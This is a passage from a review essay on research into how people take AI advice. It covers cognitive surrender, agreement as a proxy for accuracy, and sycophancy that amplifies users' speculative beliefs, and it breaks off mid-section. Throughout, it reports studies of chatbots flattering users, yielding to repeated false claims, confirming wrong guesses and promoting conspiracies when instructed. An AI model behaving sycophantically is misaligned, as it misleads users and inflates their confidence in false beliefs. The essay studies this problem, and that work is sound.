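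In the first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles, and two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

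The 80 percent figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and people without it got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong. Accuracy is a better measure of influence. People without the chatbot answered 45.8 percent of puzzles correctly, while those with access to it answered 71.0 percent correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. If the whole 14-point drop from wrong answers came from the 53 percent of puzzles where people opened the chat, those answers lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points, which is still a large effect.

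People's confidence averaged 77.0 percent with access to the chatbot and 65.3 percent without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave assigned access at random, so the chatbot probably caused the increase. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle, and they were no more confident when the chatbot had been right than when it had been wrong.

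The third experiment also tested a way to make people more careful. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers they saw from the chatbot, compared with 20 percent in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right answers. This improvement was bigger than the one payment alone produced on the film questions, possibly because the feedback showed people that the chatbot made mistakes. The comparison is rough, though, because people can check a puzzle by doing the arithmetic but can't work out the answer to a film question, such as the color of a turtle.

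Shaw and Nave call the habit of adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender," and they attribute it partly to the chatbot's fluent, confident answers. They didn't vary fluency or confidence, and they list fluency only as a probable influence on how readily people surrender. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that Shaw and Nave's experiments did not test whether human-like cues cause the behavior.

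### Confidence before and after advice

People don't always become more confident in themselves after seeing an AI's answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI on a seven-point scale before and after writing each plan. GPT-4 had written the advice in advance, and participants saw a notice that AI systems can make mistakes.

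In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they asked for it 81 percent of the time. Those who declined it became more confident in themselves than those who took it. But people who decline advice may differ from those who take it, so the second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not.

This time, the advice made people more confident in the AI but had no overall effect on their confidence in themselves (p = 0.999). Colombatto and colleagues still conclude that advice boosts self-confidence, because it weakened the link between people's confidence before and after the task (p = 0.042). People who began less sure of themselves than average ended up slightly surer with advice than without it, while those who began surer than average ended up slightly less sure. This is weak evidence for a general boost, and the advice also didn't affect people's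 self-confidence when they later planned an event without help.

The result may differ from the one for film questions because most people already know something about planning a dinner party, so an AI's answer adds less to their confidence that they can do it than when they have no idea what color the turtle is.

The planning study also tested whether people noticed gaps in well-written advice. The researchers secretly removed three important steps from each piece of advice. People who saw the advice included 18 percent of the removed steps in their own plans, compared with 25 percent for people who planned alone. The advice was still useful overall, since their plans covered 56 percent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44 percent for people who planned alone. But they seem to have relied on it without checking for gaps. Readers can easily miss what smooth text omits, such as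 screens and poor sleep in the explanation about flickering lights.

### A chatty assistant and false health advice

In September 2026, news outlets reported that a conversational style made people more confident in false health advice. The reports were based on Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, an experiment with 477 adults published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. According to McVerry's (2026) Penn State University press release, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, including a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

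The Russian newspaper Век (2026), in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье*, describes the two versions of the assistant, both of which followed a script. Unlike the plain version, the chatty one greeted participants, made small talk, referred to details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if it were typing.

Liao and Sundar found that people trusted the chatty assistant more because it made them less likely to think of machines as mechanical and incapable of judgment. It didn't make them think the assistant was more accurate or objective. The researchers assigned the style at random, so the style itself can explain the change in how people saw the assistant. It is less certain that this change led people to trust the assistant more, because people who already trusted it might also have described it as less like a machine.

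The news reports go further than the experiment, which measured trust and credibility after a single conversation, not changes in people's belief in a health claim. The experiment also isn't really a test of fluency, because greetings and small talk make an assistant seem friendlier without making a claim about ginger easier to read. Showing the text letter by letter may even slow readers down. The result is closer to Yazan and colleagues' finding that users agreed more often with a cheerful chatbot's wrong answers.

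Checking reduced the effect. Some participants had to click a button to verify the information before they could continue, others could choose whether to click, a third group saw only a cue that they couldn't act on, and a fourth had no way to verify. People who clicked found the information less credible, but the cue alone made little difference. When people could choose, only 61 of 122 clicked, so the option to check left about half of them with the false claim, at least in this setting.

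### Does adding a written justification help?

If fluent text is persuasive in itself, people should follow an AI's answer more often when it comes with a well-written justification. Peter Zhang tested this in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (2023), a judge-advisor experiment in which 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions across 25 academic subjects. Some students saw only an answer from one of OpenAI's GPT models, and others also saw a written justification.

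The justification made no significant difference to how much weight students gave the advice. It also didn't matter whether Zhang described the advisor as an AI chatbot or a human expert. Students gave the advice more weight when they didn't know the subject, when they had used ChatGPT before, and when the advisor's earlier advice had been accurate.

Justifications helped students tell right advice from wrong and revise their answers accordingly. This may be why the average weight they gave the advice didn't change. If a good justification makes people follow right advice more and a bad one makes them follow wrong advice less, the two effects can cancel out. An unchanged average therefore doesn't show that the text had no influence.

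The result is still evidence against a strong effect of fluency, because students who saw a paragraph of smooth prose followed the advice no more than those who saw only an answer. But 118 students are too few to rule out a small effect, and models in 2023 made more mistakes that a student could spot. Newer models write more convincing justifications, which could make their remaining mistakes harder to notice.

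Later evidence on confidence conflicts with this. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident in a model's answer but no better at telling whether it was right. Their participants estimated the chance that the model was right, while Zhang's decided whether to change their own answer, which may take more persuasion. The woman with the headaches has a suspicion but no worked-out answer to defend, so a fluent explanation might make her more confident about the lights even if it wouldn't change the mind of someone who disagreed.

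## Why does agreement make an advisor more convincing?

When an advisor agrees with a person, she usually becomes surer of her own answer and thinks better of the advisor. Both reactions are reasonable if the advisor reached the answer independently, but much less so if she had already told the advisor what she thought, as people usually do with an AI assistant. The woman with the headaches, for example, tells the assistant that she suspects the lights before it has said anything about them.

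### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

People know whether advice matches their own view, even though they often never learn whether it was right. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people use this agreement in place of feedback. Someone who is usually right can expect a good advisor to agree with her often, because both tend to reach the correct answer.

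For questions with two possible answers, it is easy to work out how often they will agree. If the person is right on a share a of questions and the advisor on a share b, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. A person who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80 percent of the time on 62 percent of questions, and with one who is right 60 percent of the time on 54 percent. The better advisor does agree more, but 20 points of accuracy have shrunk to 8 points of agreement, so it takes many questions to notice.

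Judging an advisor by agreement also works only if the person is good at the task. If she is right only half the time, every advisor will agree with her half the time, so she can't use agreement to decide which one to trust. If she is usually wrong, the better advisor will agree with her less. Agreement is therefore a poor guide on the questions where people most need advice.

Our 70-percent judge also can't discover that an advisor is better than she is just by counting agreements, because even a perfect advisor would agree with her on only 70 percent of questions. She can get around this by taking her own confidence into account. If she is 95 percent sure of an answer and the advisor disagrees, the advisor is probably wrong, but if she is only 55 percent sure, the disagreement is weak evidence against the advisor.

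Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can learn this way. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for a sixth of a second and judged which box held more. They rated their confidence, heard recorded advice from one of four invented advisors, and answered again. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answers were right about 71 percent of the time. Two advisors were right 80 percent of the time and two were right 60 percent of the time, regardless of the participant's first answer. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others got no feedback on individual answers.

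More accurate advisors had more influence, both on people who got feedback about which advice was right and on people who didn't. So did advisors who said "I'm sure" only when they were right. People with and without feedback did not reliably differ. The effects were small, and among people without feedback, the differences in stated trust between advisors fell just short of significance. Still, people without feedback had some sense of which advisors were good.

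### When agreement and accuracy conflict

In the second experiment, with 46 more people, the advisors' answers depended on the participant's. This let Pescetelli and Yeung create one advisor who often agreed but was often wrong, and another who was usually right but agreed less. The last two columns of the table, which follow from the design, give the chance that the participant's first answer is right. Before any advice, that chance is 70 percent.

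| Advisor | Advisor is right | Advisor agrees | Participant is right, if advisor agrees | Participant is right, if advisor disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agrees often | 80% | 80% | 81% | 25% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 80% | 60% | 92% | 38% |
| Inaccurate, agrees often | 60% | 80% | 69% | 75% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 60% | 60% | 75% | 63% |

The inaccurate advisor who agrees often agrees with the participant's wrong answers slightly more often than with his right ones, so her agreement should make him slightly less confident and her disagreement slightly more. Agreement from the accurate advisor who agrees less often is the strongest evidence that he is right, because she rarely agrees with a wrong answer.

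Participants who got feedback mostly trusted the accurate advisors. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on how often the advisor agreed with them, and accuracy made no detectable difference. Accurate advisors still had slightly more influence on these participants' answers (p = 0.05), though agreement mattered more. Confidence may explain why accuracy had this influence, since people tend to feel surer when they are right, and an advisor who mainly agrees with right answers will therefore mainly agree with confident ones.

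Agreement also raised trust, though less than accuracy did, among people who heard feedback after every trial. These people didn't need agreement as a substitute for feedback, so its use as a substitute can't fully explain why it raises trust. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already thinks, as another explanation.

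Paying attention to one's own confidence can mislead too. In a third experiment, with 48 people, three advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One tended to back right answers that the participant was already confident about. Another tended to back right answers that the participant was unsure about, where support is more useful. The third agreed regardless of confidence. With feedback, people trusted the advisor who backed their unsure answers more than the one who backed their confident ones. Without feedback, they gave the highest ratings to the advisor who backed their confident answers. The no-feedback group had only 23 people, and that advisor's lead was statistically clear only over the third advisor. Still, the result fits the prediction that, without feedback, people trust those who share their firmest opinions.

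### Agreement that carries no information

Agreement is evidence that the person is right only if the advisor's answer is independent. An advisor may have heard the person's answer first, read the same article, or had something to gain by agreeing. In each case, the two would agree even if the person were wrong.

In *Spurious consensus and opinion revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) asked participants to estimate the calories in various foods, then revise their estimates after seeing other people's. Some of the estimates they saw were drawn at random. Others were chosen because they were close to the participant's first answer, so the apparent consensus was a product of the selection. People were more confident after seeing the chosen estimates, but their final answers were less accurate. The random estimates often contradicted one another, but they contained information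 that the chosen ones lacked.

Yaniv found in 2004 that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate. This is reasonable for a well-informed person, because a very different figure is probably a mistake, but for someone who is guessing, a large gap is just as likely to mean that their own figure is wrong.

In a study by Schultze and colleagues, students who estimated distances gained the most confidence from the advice closest to their own estimates. That advice was only their own estimate slightly altered, so it contained no information about the true distance. Their added confidence was understandable because they believed the advice came from someone else. Someone who types her theory into a chatbot is in a different position, because she knows the chatbot had her theory when it responded.

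Shared sources are harder to spot. The woman may have got her idea from an article about flickering lights that her colleague also read and that was in the assistant's training data. If all three now agree, she has roughly one piece of evidence, though it will feel like more.

People seem to treat an AI's agreement as additional support. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 135 adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex," a chatbot playing a human doctor. When an AI system giving a second opinion agreed with the doctor's recommendation, participants found the doctor more credible. When it disagreed, they saw the medical question as more uncertain and the doctor as lazier. A second opinion deserves that much influence only if it could easily have been different, which may not be true when an AI reads the doctor's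 recommendation before giving its own.

### What counts as sycophancy?

Sycophancy means agreeing with and flattering users more than the evidence warrants. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three types, according to whether the assistant goes along with the user's factual claims, judgments or feelings. An assistant might tell the woman that office lights are a well-known cause of headaches like hers (a factual claim), that she was right to blame them (a judgment), or that she has every reason to be furious with her employer (a feeling).

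Assistants can also be sycophantic while contradicting what the user said. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that they did what was right for them, it has rejected their statement but still told them what they probably hoped to hear. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "social sycophancy" for the broader pattern of excessively protecting the user's self-image.

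Human flatterers usually want something, but an AI model can flatter without such a motive. Du and colleagues trace its flattery to its training data and training objectives. They also note two other differences. A model may state a view and then abandon it when the user pushes back without a new argument. These conversations are also usually private, so nobody else is there to express doubt.

A sycophantic reply may well be true. If the lights are causing the woman's headaches, "yes" is the right answer, even from an assistant that would have said yes to anything. One can't identify sycophancy from a single correct reply, but one can test for it by changing the user's opinion while keeping the evidence the same. If the assistant blames the lights when she suspects the lights and her screen when she suspects the screen, its agreement is no evidence of what is causing the headaches.

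Most assistants would fall somewhere between that extreme and full independence. If an assistant answers independently and is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions, its agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), so a user who was 50 percent sure should become 90 percent sure. If the same assistant simply agrees on half of all questions and answers independently on the rest, it will agree with 95 percent of users who are right and 55 percent of those who are wrong. Its agreement then multiplies the odds by only about 1.7, so the same user should become only 63 percent sure.

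An objection from this assistant is as informative as before, because the assistant disagrees only when it answers independently. The objection still divides the user's odds of being right by 9, so if she was 50 percent sure, she should now be 10 percent sure. The more readily an assistant agrees, the less weight a user should give its agreement, but she should give its objections just as much weight.

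### Do people discount agreement from an AI?

The evidence suggests that people give more weight to an AI's agreement than to its disagreement. Atamer, Pinto and colleagues (2026) studied 482 adults who considered three dilemmas with an AI that agreed or disagreed with them. Agreement made people more confident in their position, but disagreement didn't significantly lower their confidence. They also saw the disagreeing AI as more machine-like. Perhaps they set its objection aside because they thought a machine had failed to understand the situation. But disagreement may also have lowered their confidence by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

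A dilemma has no agreed answer, so we can't say that the people who became more confident were wrong. But the asymmetry is worrying, because if agreement can raise confidence and disagreement can't lower it, a person who keeps consulting an AI may grow more confident even if it agrees only half the time.

People may also fail to notice bias in a chatbot that agrees with them. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on three experiments in which participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. Chatbots that always agree and those that always disagree are both biased.

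An AI can still change minds by disagreeing. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 argued against students' answers to reasoning questions, and most of the students ended up choosing its answer. But the students felt unsure about those questions, and the model gave arguments, which is very different from just learning that an AI disagrees about a dilemma.

An AI may have an advantage over a person in changing people's minds. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people talked with an AI that the researchers had told to persuade them. Participants who knew it was an AI argued less, used words like "but" and "however" less often, and were persuaded more than those who believed they were talking to another person.

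Tomaino thinks people don't bother to argue with an AI because they assume it can't be persuaded. Arguing strengthens people's own positions because they have to come up with reasons for them. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that it could be persuaded, and when they gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when people couldn't reply to the message. This last result may help reconcile the experiments, because an AI that merely registers its disagreement gives people no arguments to listen to. But this is a guess, because Tomaino compared an AI with a supposed human, not agreement with disagreement.

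### Being told you were in the right

Other experiments on agreeable AI concern personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, affirmed what users said they had done. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had decided against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. Reddit users' moral judgments can be mistaken, but the researchers got similar results when they used other people's judgments as the standard. The models tested are no longer current.

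They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people (an earlier version of the paper had two experiments and 1,604 people). In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either affirmed their actions or sided with the forum. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had made either affirming or disapproving. The affirming version took users' side about as often as commercial models did. Afterwards, everyone used seven-point scales to rate how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologizing.

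| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Felt in the right: affirming minus disapproving AI | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willing to make amends: affirming minus disapproving AI | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

These are big differences for a single reply or a short chat. They are smaller for people's own conflicts, possibly because people already had a view of the conflict and knew things the AI didn't. Participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. In an unplanned analysis of these messages, 75 percent of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an affirming one.

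The reply's tone made no significant difference to people's judgments. A warm, human-like reply had about the same effect as a neutral, machine-like one with the same message. Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the "human" reply more and thought it better, but the supposed source made no significant difference to how right they felt, so general doubts about AI evidently did little to protect them from the reply's influence.

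The effect was stronger among people who saw the advisor as objective. Participants often called the affirming AI "objective," "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their side of the story. They weren't randomly assigned to see it as objective, so seeing it that way could be a result of being convinced as well as a cause. The finding still fits the inference from agreement, because a person who believes she judged the quarrel fairly will naturally think an advisor who reaches the same verdict is fair too.

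These experiments compare an AI that affirms with one that disapproves, but they have no condition without an AI. The gap of about one point in the live chats could therefore mean that affirmation made people surer, that disapproval made them less sure, or both. The results from Atamer and colleagues suggest that affirmation was the main cause, but their dilemmas and procedure were different. In the imagined conflicts, participants had no opinion before they read the reply, so the difference there may reflect ordinary persuasion in two directions more than the effect of being agreed with. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to record people's views before and after the chat. Wu and colleagues did this for factual claims and opinions, and measured separately whether people changed sides and how much their conviction changed.

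It is also less clear that anyone was misled in the live chats. The forum had condemned the behavior in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the participants' own behavior, and some of them may have been in the right. According to the earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes so that people's views could change. However, the affirming AI mentioned the other person's point of view significantly less often than the disapproving AI did.

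The researchers found that people often took an AI's neutral replies as approval, which complicates using a neutral AI as a baseline. If someone states a belief and asks what to do next, an assistant that goes straight to suggestions appears to accept the belief. For example, if a woman writes that her office lights are giving her headaches and asks how to get them changed, a helpful draft of an email to the building manager could reassure her that she has found the cause, even though the assistant never considered whether she was right.

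## Can an assistant strengthen a speculative belief the user brought?

An assistant can make people more confident in an idea they already had without giving them a good reason. The clearest evidence comes from assistants that researchers instructed to agree with users. Evidence on ordinary assistants is mixed, and in the largest experiment a short chat moved people away from their initial view.

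### How a hunch could grow

A speculative belief is one with too little evidence to settle it. Suppose the woman with the headaches thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her office lights are the cause. She tells an assistant that she suspects them, and it replies that flickering lights can cause headaches and that the timing would fit. When she asks how to deal with the flicker, the assistant suggests asking for new panels, "since the current ones are triggering your headaches." It has now stated her suspicion as fact, although nobody has checked the lights. If she takes this as a second opinion, she will probably state the idea more firmly next time, and the assistant may build on it again.

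Amplification means becoming more certain of a view, or moving to a more extreme one, without new evidence that justifies the change. To see how large it could be, suppose a user thinks the assistant is three times as likely to agree with a right idea as with a wrong one. She starts with odds of 0.25 (a 20 percent probability) that her idea is right and multiplies those odds by three each time the assistant agrees.

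| Times the assistant has agreed | Her odds | Her belief | Justified belief if the assistant always agrees | Justified belief if it judged once and then repeated itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 43% | 20% | 43% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% | 43% |
| 3 | 6.75 | 87% | 20% | 43% |

An assistant that always agrees gives her no evidence, so she should stay at 20 percent. The last column is for an assistant that is three times as likely to agree with a right idea as with a wrong one. Its first agreement justifies a rise to 43 percent, but repeating it justifies no further rise. If she counts each repetition as new evidence, she can end up much too sure even with an honest assistant.

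This loop works only if what she says affects what the assistant says, and if she doesn't allow for that.

### Does stating a belief change the assistant's answer?

A user's wording easily swayed early language models. The University of Waterloo's *Large language models validate misinformation, research finds* describes tests on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that newer ones have replaced. Researchers either asked whether a statement was true or wrote "I think" before it and asked whether they were right. GPT-3 agreed with between 4.8 and 26 percent of false statements, depending on the category, and adding "I think" made it more likely to agree.

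Newer models are still affected by wording, but a flat statement sways them more than "I think" does. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured how often models adopted a user's wrong answer to questions about images. These are the results when the user gave the wrong answer in a single message:

| Model | Stated as a fact | Stated as a belief | Stated as a conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79% | 30% | 18% |
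| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 12% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67% | 44% | 53% |

Perhaps "I believe" signals to the model that the answer is an opinion and may need checking. If so, the risk is greatest once a user stops presenting her idea as a hunch. The woman did this when she went from suspecting the lights to asking how to deal with the flicker.

*Not One Belief* (2026) similarly found that, for short factual answers, almost all of a user's influence on the model comes from the specific answer they name, and very little from their stance. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that models might be swayed by a claim in the prompt no matter who made it. Some of what looks like flattery may therefore be a general tendency to trust whatever the prompt contains.

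Questions can contain claims too. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a study in which researchers asked chatbots about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in various films. The chatbots reported such references far more often than they occur, and a follow-up prompt increased agreement with the false claim by 28 percent.

A wrong suggestion is more persuasive to a model when it comes with reasons. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models' performance on a set of exercises fell by an average of 34 percent when the user's wrong suggestion included a worked justification, compared with 11 and 7 percent when it was presented in two other ways. The justifications were wrong answers that a model had produced earlier, so someone who pastes reasons from one chat into another may have a similar effect.

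### What happens when the user keeps insisting?

Repeating a plain falsehood is a fairly weak way to get a model to agree. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues tested seven models, all now superseded. The researchers wrote 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants," and repeated each one 50 times in a single conversation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet affirmed the falsehood in four of its 5,000 replies (0.08 percent). GPT-3.5 had the highest rate, at 12.3 percent, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro at 3.1 percent, and the others stayed below 1.5 percent.

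GPT-3.5 affirmed more statements when they were repeated, from 3 of the 100 the first time to 18 the fiftieth, sometimes switching back and forth in between. All seven models did worse on obscure topics, according to the university's account, *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*. Four corrected all their errors when the researchers showed them their false replies in a new conversation. This suggests that the earlier conversation probably caused those errors, rather than a gap in the models' knowledge.

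More recent tests also find that models can give way when users insist. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that three models more often abandoned correct answers they could demonstrably give when the user stated wrong opinions over several rounds rather than once. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, describes a November 2026 report from UNESCO and University College London. Researchers took climate questions that 15 models had answered correctly, then disagreed, posed as experts or made up evidence. All 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers. When Illingworth tried something similar in 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one of the three gave way.

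In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, every model tested, including GPT-5, rejected 11 vaccine myths even when the user posed as a convinced believer. But doctors and journalists have refuted those myths many times, and models have learned from what they wrote. Models have no such writing to learn from when a woman has a hunch about the lights in her office. The seven older models did worse on obscure topics, so assistants may be least reliable on personal hunches like hers, though none of these tests included one.

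### Can true examples mislead?

An assistant can mislead a user by choosing true examples that fit her idea. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove this for a user who reasons perfectly but assumes that the examples are a fair sample. On average, such users get no closer to the truth, but they tend to become surer of the guess they stated.

The headache example shows how both can be true. Suppose 100 people each give the lights a 20 percent chance of being the cause, and 20 of them name the lights while 80 name another cause. The assistant gives an example that points to the lights 75 percent of the time to people who named them and 25 percent of the time to everyone else. The 35 people who get such an example raise their estimate to 43 percent, and the other 65 lower theirs to about 8 percent. Everyone's belief has changed without anyone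 learning anything about the lights, but the average is still 20 percent.

The proof assumes that people name each cause as often as they think it likely. In practice, people tend to ask about the cause they suspect. If all 100 people named the lights, confidence in that cause would rise to 43 percent for 75 of them and fall to 8 percent for the other 25, so the average would rise to 34 percent. The proof may therefore understate the problem for someone who always asks about the same idea.

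Batista and Griffiths tested their argument on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as even numbers that go up by two. They can discover that mistake from a sequence like 2-8-14, but not from one like 8-10-12, which fits both rules.

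| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8% | – |
| Gave sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with sequences that fit their guess and fell by 15.8 points with sequences that contradicted it. This is direct evidence that examples that fit a wrong idea can make people surer of it.

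The study is weaker evidence that the ordinary chatbot made anyone worse off, because no group did the puzzle without AI. In Wason's original experiment, people picked sequences that fit their guesses without any help, so these participants might have done just as badly alone. Dropout also differed between groups, with 16 percent of those who saw random numbers giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The difference in discovery rates between people shown sequences that fit their guess and people shown sequences that contradicted it could be due to chance.

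### Can a rational person spiral into a false belief?

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated what could happen over a much longer conversation. Their simulated user starts 50 percent sure of a false claim. In each of 100 rounds, she states either the claim or its opposite, choosing each with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot has two relevant facts and tells her one. Each fact has a 60 percent chance of supporting the truth and a 40 percent chance of supporting the false claim, so every fact she hears multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5.

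An impartial reply gives one of the two facts at random, while a sycophantic reply supports whatever the user just said, inventing a fact if necessary. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies, simulated 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted how many users ever became 99 percent sure of the false claim. Reaching that level of certainty takes 12 more facts for the claim than against it.

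An impartial chatbot misled hardly any users, but one that was sycophantic in every reply misled half. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that invented facts regardless of the user's opinion misled fewer users than a sycophantic one, so agreeing with users did harm beyond that of the false facts.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the simulation, when a user states the false claim, at least one of the two facts available to the chatbot supports it 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²), and a sycophantic chatbot will choose a supporting fact whenever there is one. An impartial chatbot would support the claim only 40 percent of the time. A user who keeps stating the false claim will therefore hear more evidence for it than against it once about 42 percent of replies are sycophantic.

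Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. These users became convinced of the false claim far less often. But when 10 to 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, they were still more likely to be convinced than users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50 percent, the chatbot agreed so often that they noticed and stopped trusting it. A chatbot that gave only true facts misled these users more often than one that could invent facts, because its bias was harder to detect.

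If users' assumptions about the chatbot are correct, however, the odds they assign to a false claim can't rise on average. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, implies that at most about one in 99 such users who start at even odds will ever be 99 percent sure of the claim, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. The high rates in the simulation come from users who are "ideal" in how they reason but wrongly believed the chatbot was impartial.

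The simulated user also has no other source of information and treats the hundredth fact as if it were as new as the first. Real users can ask a friend or look at the lights, and they may notice that the reasons have started to repeat. The simulation shows that the loop doesn't require foolish users, but it can't be used to estimate how common the loop is.

### Political views and conspiracy theories

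In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied opinions that people already held, in three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, as Hedrih describes, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot that had no special instructions, one with a chatbot that validated their views, and one with a chatbot that questioned them. A fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their attitude to gun control, and how certain they were of it, before and after the conversation. Later experiments added abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and used newer models, including GPT-5.

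*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that validating chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that questioned people's views had the opposite effect. Chatbots with no special instructions had no effect on attitudes. A chatbot told to agree can therefore amplify political views, but these experiments don't show that an ordinary one does.

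In the third experiment, some chatbots gave people facts that supported their side, and others just validated them. The one-sided facts caused most of the change in people's attitudes, while validation accounted for most of their enjoyment of the chat. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found something similar for ranked-choice voting, a policy many people know little about. Slanted information strongly affected people's attitudes, and a sycophantic tone affected them less.

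Conspiracy theories are closer to speculative beliefs, at least for people who are undecided about them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Models told to promote the theory and allowed to lie raised people's belief substantially, while models told to argue against it lowered belief. People trusted AI more after hearing the theory promoted. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theory, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote it.

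These models were instructed to persuade, so the experiment doesn't test sycophancy. It does show that talking to an AI about a dubious idea can strengthen or weaken people's belief in it, depending on what the AI argues. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people named a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held, and a model argued against it with facts. Their confidence in the belief fell by about the same amount whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

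### Evidence that ordinary assistants pull people back

Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatting with an ordinary assistant to having no conversation. About 1,500 Americans each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much money to give a stranger or how much tax somebody owed. For each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or first chatted for about three minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The suggested opening message stated their leaning. Some of the chatbots had extra instructions to help people feel confident in that leaning.

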